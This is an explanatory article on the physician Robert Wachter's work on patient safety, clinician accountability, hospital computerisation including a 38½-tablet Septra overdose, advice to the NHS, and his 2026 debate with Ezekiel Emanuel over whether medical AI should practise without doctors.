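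Leape, Donald Berwick and David Bates objected in JAMA in 2002 that this ranking favoured practices already tested in trials, which were mostly ordinary medical treatments. Safety measures that seemed obviously sensible had often not been tested this way. Their best example was anaesthesia, which had become much safer through many small changes that nobody had tested individually. According to the 1999 report, deaths from anaesthesia fell from two per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Wachter's team replied that plausible ideas can fail, do harm or use up money that would save more lives elsewhere.

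Both sides had a point, because a hospital doesn't need a trial before it moves a lethal drug off an open shelf but might want one before it buys an expensive computer system. Even tested treatments could do harm. In 2008 a large trial called POISE found that starting a beta-blocker just before surgery prevented heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. Wachter also helped lead a 2013 update, which picked out ten of 41 strategies for hospitals to adopt (UCSF, 2013). Common-sense measures fared better than in the first report, with hand hygiene and checklists before surgery among the ten.

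He also edited two websites for the same agency. WebM&M, launched in 2003, publishes errors that health workers report in confidence, each with an expert's commentary. It is a public version of the "morbidity and mortality" meetings where hospital doctors discuss their failures in private. PSNet, started in 2005, collects and summarises research on safety. A team at the University of California, Davis now maintains its introductory guides, including *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019), which it last reviewed in 2024.

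*Internal Bleeding*, which Wachter wrote with Shojania for the general public, grew out of the Annals series. The New York Times covered "The Wrong Patient", and a publisher asked Wachter for a book. Wachter sent three chapters and got back three pages of criticism, in which the publisher called the draft "dripping with caution" and told him to do it properly or go away. Wachter's colleagues said the publisher was rude but completely right, so he rewrote it more frankly, and he and Shojania included their own mistakes. The publisher also supplied the word "terrifying" for the subtitle, *The Truth Behind America's Terrifying Epidemic of Medical Mistakes*. The book came out in 2004, though Penn Medicine dates it to 2005.

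Wachter wrote *Understanding Patient Safety* for students and health workers. The first edition appeared in late 2007, although some references give 2008. A second followed in 2012 and a third, with Kiran Gupta, in 2017.

### When to blame someone

By 2009 Wachter thought that "it's a systems problem" had become an excuse. He argued this in the New England Journal of Medicine that October with Peter Pronovost, an anaesthetist at Johns Hopkins known for a checklist that reduced catheter infections. Their main example was hand washing. Hospitals had installed gel dispensers and put up posters years earlier, yet Wachter put typical compliance at 30% to 70% in a post on The Health Care Blog (2009). He wrote that his hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years.

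Wachter and Pronovost still thought that "no blame" was right for most errors, because punishment doesn't stop people from making honest slips. They wanted penalties for people who repeatedly ignored a proven rule that they knew and could easily follow. In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012), Wachter restated their conditions, all of which a hospital should meet first:

- The safety problem is important.
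- Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
- Staff have learned about the practice and the evidence.
- The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any side effects.
- Doctors know which behaviour they will have to answer for.
- The hospital checks compliance fairly and openly.

The penalties would come only after warnings and counselling had failed. Someone who repeatedly failed to wash their hands would retrain and lose a week's work and pay, according to Claims Journal (2009). A surgeon who kept skipping the "time-out", the pause when the team confirms the patient and the operation, would lose two weeks in the operating room. The same rules would apply to doctors and nurses. American hospitals had often disciplined nurses, whom they employed, but spared doctors, who were mostly self-employed and could take their patients elsewhere.

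Wachter had touched on this before in *Internal Bleeding*, which quoted Leape's complaint that nothing happens to doctors who ignore the rules. In 2009 it became his main point, and he was impatient for a hospital to act on it. He told Today's Hospitalist in *Is it time to put "no blame" in the corner* (2009) that he knew of no hospital with such penalties for ignoring safety practices. He expected a hospital would have to suspend only one doctor.

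His 2012 article shows how hard it is to draw the line. It opens with a 36-year-old man who had hit his head playing basketball and whom a neurologist at a larger hospital twice refused to accept as a transfer. After another doctor took him in, the neurologist stayed at home while the patient got worse overnight. By morning the man had died of a stroke caused by a torn artery. Wachter saw this as a personal failing, and most readers would agree. But the six conditions would not have covered the neurologist, because he made bad judgements about one patient rather than skipping a routine that the hospital can audit.

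### The case against punishment

Dekker and Hugh (2010) replied in the same journal that punishment makes people hide what they do. They cited a two-year study of a large facility in which penalties led people to hide evidence of rule-breaking, while pressure from colleagues worked better. They also asked who would decide which acts deserved blame. Another correspondent, Harry Peled, gave a reason to distrust the rules themselves. Safety organisations had pressed intensive care units to keep patients' blood sugar very low and told doctors who resisted that they were out of date. A large trial then found that the policy increased deaths.

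Wachter and Pronovost agreed to leave blood sugar and similar treatment standards out of any penalty scheme and to start with simple practices such as hand washing. But they still insisted on enforcement, and they suggested video cameras and secret observers because colleagues don't like to report each other. Such surveillance could damage the trust that error reporting depends on.

Wachter later helped survey 183 doctors, nurses, students and patients at UCSF. In *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices*, Driver, Katz and colleagues (2014) found considerable support for penalties, but less for failing to wash hands, Wachter's main example, than for skipping time-outs. Nurses, residents and students supported penalties much less than patients or senior doctors did, though the sample included only 20 patients and 22 senior doctors. Driver and colleagues also acknowledged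 that penalties could stifle open discussion of errors.

Some hospitals tried enforcement. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center threatened doctors with fines of up to $1,000 during an outbreak of resistant bacteria, according to *"Ethical" duty to mandate HCW flu shots* (2011). In *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence*, Talbot, Johnson and colleagues (2013) reported lasting gains at a medical centre that combined financial incentives with shared accountability. That is closer to the approach of the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wanted to hold whole teams responsible for results. In *Medical Error and Individual Accountability*, Neerukonda (2011) thought health workers might find Gawande's approach easier to accept. The evidence suggests that consequences can improve hand washing, but it doesn't show that suspending individuals works better than holding a whole team responsible.

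### Wachter's grades and later measurements

Wachter graded American patient safety twice in the journal Health Affairs. In 2004 he gave it a C+. The 1999 report had called for errors to be halved within five years, and the Commonwealth Fund (2004), which paid for the work, listed money, training, organisation and culture among the obstacles. Wachter thought that stronger regulation had helped but that error reporting had achieved little. In 2009 he raised the grade to B-. By then hospitals faced tougher inspections and had to report more errors, which gave them better reasons to invest in safety, but few had fully computerised and research was still underfunded.

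American Medical News (2009) printed the grades by category. Only five categories had a grade in both years:

| Category | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and accreditation | A- | B+ |
| Error reporting systems | C | B+ |
| Health information technology | B- | C+ |
| Malpractice system and accountability | D+ | C+ |
| Workforce and training | B | B- |

Three of the five original grades fell, so the better overall grade depended on the other two and on categories he added in 2009, such as hospital leadership (B) and the work of national and international organisations (A-). Most of these categories also measure effort, and a hospital can report more errors and pass stricter inspections without harming fewer patients. Wachter himself called the difficulty of measuring safety a serious obstacle.

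Later measurements of harm conflict. In 2015 Wachter told Penn Medicine that there was substantial evidence of safer care, though he didn't know how much credit hospitalists deserved. The best support for him came from a 2022 JAMA study of 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals, which found that adverse events had fallen significantly over the previous decade (UConn Today, *JAMA Study*). But federal inspectors found that a quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018, according to Healthcare Dive. Bates and colleagues found at least one adverse event in 24% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals that year (*Adverse Event Rates Still High Among Hospitalized Patients*, 2023).

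That 24% isn't comparable to the 3.7% found in New York in 1984, because Bates's team used clues in the records to flag suspicious cases and counted kinds of harm that the earlier researchers had left out. The JAMA study is better evidence of a trend because it tracked the same list of events from year to year, although hospitals may have improved most on the events they knew someone was counting.

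The newest figures, reported by ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, cover deaths in 715 American hospitals. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, deaths fell after the pandemic and by 2024 had returned to their earlier downward trend. This is encouraging, but better treatments also lower hospital death rates, as does discharging dying patients to hospices or nursing homes.

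## How did Wachter come to health IT and then to AI?

Wachter came to health IT through patient safety. He had expected computers to end many of the errors he wrote about, such as test results that nobody acted on because the paper was lost. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) describes how his career ran from handwritten cards in shoeboxes to multimillion-dollar record systems.

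In 2009 Congress set aside about $30 billion for hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic health records. Wachter came to think the switch had happened too fast. In a 2015 speech reported by MDedge, he told hospitalists that most industries go digital over 10 or 20 years, so the early users find the problems and people learn to deal with them. Because of the federal money, health care skipped that stage, and doctors got systems that were harder to use than their own phones.

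His view changed most after an overdose at his own hospital in 2013, which prompted him to write his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

### An order for 38½ tablets

The patient, whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia, was 16 and had a rare genetic disease that made him prone to infections. He had come to UCSF's children's hospital for a fairly routine colonoscopy, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. He needed one double-strength tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day.

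Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient that doctors use to set the dose. For children under 40 kg, the ordering screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. After a text message from the pharmacist about her first order, the young doctor reopened the screen, typed "160" and clicked "Accept", according to a passage of the book on the blog Isegoria. She thought she had ordered 160 mg, but she had ordered 160 mg for every kilogram. For a boy of about 38.5 kg that comes to 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets. (EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, says that the pharmacist entered the dose, but Wachter says it was the doctor.)

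Wachter recalls in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the computer warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the overdose, and that both clicked out of the alerts. Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore computer warnings because most are false or trivial. *Alert Fatigue*, an introductory guide, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than two million alerts in one month, or about a thousand per bed per day. Nobody can investigate that many warnings, so staff learn to dismiss them, including the few that matter.

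A pharmacy robot then packed the tablets. A pharmacist counting them out by hand would probably have wondered why one boy needed so many. The nurse, who was working on an unfamiliar ward that night, thought the dose was odd, but the barcode scanner confirmed that it matched the order. The scanner can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug, but not that the order itself is wrong. She unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and Garcia swallowed them all. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), but he survived.

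When Wachter asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid he was to take all those pills, and then she started crying.

KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists several causes that UCSF's investigation found. The ordering program was too complex, the pharmacy was busy and distracting, and the hospital's culture may have discouraged people from questioning their seniors or the computer. This is the systems approach again, but automation added a new problem. Because the robot and the scanner both treated the order as correct, these apparent safeguards made a wrong dose look as if someone had checked it. The writer Nicholas Carr, on his blog Rough Type, thought the case showed nearly every known problem with automation.

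Wachter didn't want hospitals to go back to paper, which had also caused plenty of overdoses. He wanted fewer and better alerts, modeled on aviation, because aircraft makers had faced the same problem and limited cockpit warnings to what a pilot needs to know. He also wanted designers to watch how doctors and nurses actually work, and hospitals to encourage staff to speak up when an order looks strange. Some fixes add work for doctors. If the screen had left the unit blank, the doctor would have had to choose it, but every other doctor would also have had to choose a unit for every order.

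The overdose shows how several checks can fail together, which became important to Wachter's thinking about AI. A single case isn't enough to judge whether computers have made hospitals safer overall.

### Advice to the NHS

In late 2015 the British government asked Wachter to chair a group advising on how to computerise England's hospitals. Family doctors there had started using computers in the 1980s and were almost fully digital by the mid-2000s, but hospitals were far behind. A national programme launched in 2002 had mostly failed by the time the government closed it in 2011, because it was too centralised, ignored the people who would use the systems and tried to do too much too quickly.

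The National Advisory Group on Health Information Technology in England's *Making IT work* (2016) repeated much of the argument of *The Digital Doctor*. Wachter's group advised the National Health Service (NHS) that it was "better to get digitisation right than to do it quickly". The Treasury had offered £4.2 billion, which the group thought too little to pay for every hospital trust, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. It proposed two stages:

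- From 2016 to 2019, the money would go to trusts that were ready to computerise or already had good systems.
- From 2020 to 2023, the other trusts would follow, probably with more government money.

After 2023 the subsidies would stop, and regulators would treat a trust that was still largely on paper as failing on quality and safety.

The advice on staffing was more unusual. The group wanted an average trust to employ at least five clinicians with advanced training in information technology, led by someone who reported directly to the chief executive or the board. It also wanted £42 million, 1% of the total, to build this workforce. It warned ministers that financial savings might take ten years or more.

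That warning came from research on other industries. Companies bought computers and saw little gain for years, a pattern the economist Erik Brynjolfsson named the "productivity paradox" in 1993. The gains came only after the companies had improved the technology and reorganised the work around it.

NHS England had appointed its first national chief clinical information officer that July, before the group published its advice. In 2019 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, set up a body called NHSX to lead the digital work, according to The Health Foundation. But when the British Medical Association later reported that doctors were losing millions of hours a year to inadequate IT, Wachter wrote on Twitter that the need his group had identified was "still there". The timetable depended on a second round of funding that nobody had promised.

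### Two papers on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, Wachter and Brynjolfsson asked in JAMA whether generative AI, which produces text and other content, would also take years to bring benefits in health care. They thought the delay might be shorter because people can use a chatbot without much training and hospitals already had the electronic records that AI needs. Health care leaders had also learned from earlier health IT that they would have to change jobs and routines as well as buy software.

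Wachter still holds this view of electronic records. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he argues that they disappointed people who expected them to transform medicine, when they could only lay the foundation.

Wachter was more worried in his second paper, published in JAMA in 2024 with Julia Adler-Milstein, who studies health IT at UCSF, and Donald Redelmeier. Hospitals were promising to use AI safely by having a doctor check its output. The three argued that this is a weak safeguard because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes by a machine that is usually right. The better the AI gets, the less practice doctors have at catching its errors and the more they trust it, much as Garcia's nurse had trusted a barcode scanner.

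Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, asked Wachter whether it is fair to make a doctor responsible for catching an error after the AI has been right 20 times in a row. Wachter told Health Populi that the doctor is the one "who's going to get sued" (*Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care*, 2026).

### A Giant Leap

Wachter took leave in 2025 to finish *A Giant Leap*, his book on AI in health care, for which he talked to Mello and others. It came out in early 2026. He argues that AI differs from earlier medical technology because it can do things doctors thought only they could do, such as diagnosing a difficult case or showing empathy. He called AI's rapid spread "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" in an interview for *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026).

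Wachter thinks health care has mostly started in the right place, with AI scribes. A scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. He says this doesn't transform medicine, but it deals with the typing during appointments that annoys both doctors and patients. The doctor can also spot mistakes in the note, having been in the room. But that still depends on a busy person reading a draft that is nearly always right, which is the weakness Wachter described in 2024.

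He is optimistic partly because the present system is so bad. He expects AI to bring a "golden age" of medicine, but he also sees several hazards. In The Doctor's Art's *AI and the Biggest Experiment in Medicine*, he discussed what could go wrong when an industry so focused on revenue adopts AI. In KFF's *AI* (2026), he considered whether future doctors will be "curators" of a machine's suggestions instead of diagnosticians. Such doctors might have trouble telling when a suggestion was wrong.

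Some critics thought he wasn't cautious enough. In January 2026 the New York Times published his essay under the headline "Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life". He wrote that he used to stop colleagues in the hospital for quick advice on hard cases, but now did so far less. The linguist Emily Bender, who read the essay aloud on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, was sad to see his name on it and said that "people who really should know better have fallen for this". *Fragile bosses push RTO* (2026) quotes a passage from The Nation in which doctors who treat many people from marginalised communities wrote that they found it hard to be so bullish. The doctors also said that quality and safety were not their only concerns.

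### Should AI practise without doctors?

That August, Wachter defended doctors against a much more enthusiastic view of AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an essay in JAMA with the Penn research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the technology investor Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the online clinic Curai Health. They predicted that by 2030 AI would be ready to do some medical tasks, "maybe many", without doctors. Emanuel had become interested in the subject after Wachter sent him the manuscript of *A Giant Leap*.

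Their argument starts from evidence that AI already does better than doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses and recommending treatment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their examples. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under a doctor's care.

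They then argue that adding a doctor makes good AI worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people and AI working together. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A doctor who catches all 10 but wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions adds about 100 new mistakes. Emanuel made a similar point to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

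Wachter agreed that AI given "a curated set of facts" will often beat doctors, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. His 2024 paper made a similar point. But he disagreed about what should follow, and gave two reasons in an essay on his Substack newsletter.

The first is that real patients don't arrive with curated facts. They usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so somebody has to ask the right questions. The second is an analogy with a hotel doorman. A hotel that thinks his job is to open the door can replace him with an automatic one, then discover that he also greeted guests, found taxis and kept an eye on the street. Wachter thinks doctors similarly do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will keep valuing their other work even when AI is better at those two tasks.

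Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in September, and Wachter (2026) published their piece in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They thought the analogy failed because keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Doctors get the diagnosis wrong in about 12 million cases a year, they wrote, and 15% to 35% of older people living at home take drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for them. If AI alone would make fewer of these errors, they argued, keeping doctors for their other contributions harms patients' health. Wachter called this view "too techno-optimistic", though he agreed that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem.

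The doorman argument is hard to settle because it depends on how much patients value things that nobody has measured well. The argument about gathering facts is easier to test, and the two sides cited three studies on it.

### What the three studies tested

Wachter relied on *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of illnesses and said what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the NHS website. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the descriptions directly. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the group without chatbots.

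Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants weren't ill. Someone acting out a case might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache" when the description said it was the worst of their life, and a real patient wouldn't. The objection is reasonable but explains only part of the failure. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, yet participants often left it out of their answers. And when two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A better reason to discount the result is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind current models.

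Emanuel and Baker-Butler preferred a test of AMIE, a Google system designed to interview patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* compared AMIE with primary care physicians on 159 cases, in random order, and the raters weren't told which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. They judged its questions about the patient's main complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors. This is good evidence that an AI can ask the right questions. But the patients were trained actors working from scripts, so Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection to the British study applies here too. The consultations also took place by text chat, which suits a chatbot better than a doctor. Google used actors and text chat again in its newer study of care over several visits, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*.

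Their third study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), examined 461 video visits by real patients to an online clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. An AI first asked each patient about 25 questions and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then saw the patient and made the final decision. Reviewers rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%.

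Emanuel and Baker-Butler took this as proof that doctors did worse even with the AI's advice in front of them. The study can't show that. Doctors had to scroll down to see the advice, and Zeltzer and colleagues didn't know whether they had. There are other reasons for caution:

- The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI.
- K Health, the company that made the AI, paid for the study, and its employees helped to judge the cases.
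- The researchers chose complaints on which the AI was already known to do well, such as coughs and urinary symptoms, and left out 133 visits in which it wasn't confident enough to give full advice.
- The reviewers judged the advice itself, and nobody measured whether patients got better.

Even so, the AI got its facts directly from real patients, unedited, which counts against Wachter's first argument, at least for simple complaints. Zeltzer and colleagues also found that doctors adapted better when new information emerged during the visit, which supports his argument for harder complaints. The AI was not a large language model, so the study is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would do.

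None of the three studies compared the health of patients cared for by AI alone with that of patients cared for by a doctor using AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar complaint about the JAMA essay, saying the claim for AI "remains unproven" without real-world evidence. Emanuel agrees that more such studies are needed and blames the lack of them on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment. Commercial interests are also involved. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in his son's clinic, and The Org lists Wachter as a medical adviser to Curai.

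### His position in late 2026

Wachter and Emanuel agree on more than their argument suggests. With Alon Bergman, they have called for a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI, similar to the one for doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Wachter presumably accepts, then, that AI could sometimes treat patients alone. The American Medical Association is more protective of doctors, and insists in its August framework that they remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Two doctors at Virginia and Harvard make a narrower case in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person must still weigh a patient's circumstances and answer for the outcome.

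In October, before a speech to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), Wachter said he was hopeful that the benefits of AI would "far outweigh the downsides". He told IHI's *AI in Healthcare* that AI now gives him specialist-level knowledge in every field, though he still sometimes needs to call a cardiologist. Patients may sometimes be able to get answers without seeing a doctor. He said that AI should in theory make health care better for everyone, but that whether it will in practice is "a harder question".
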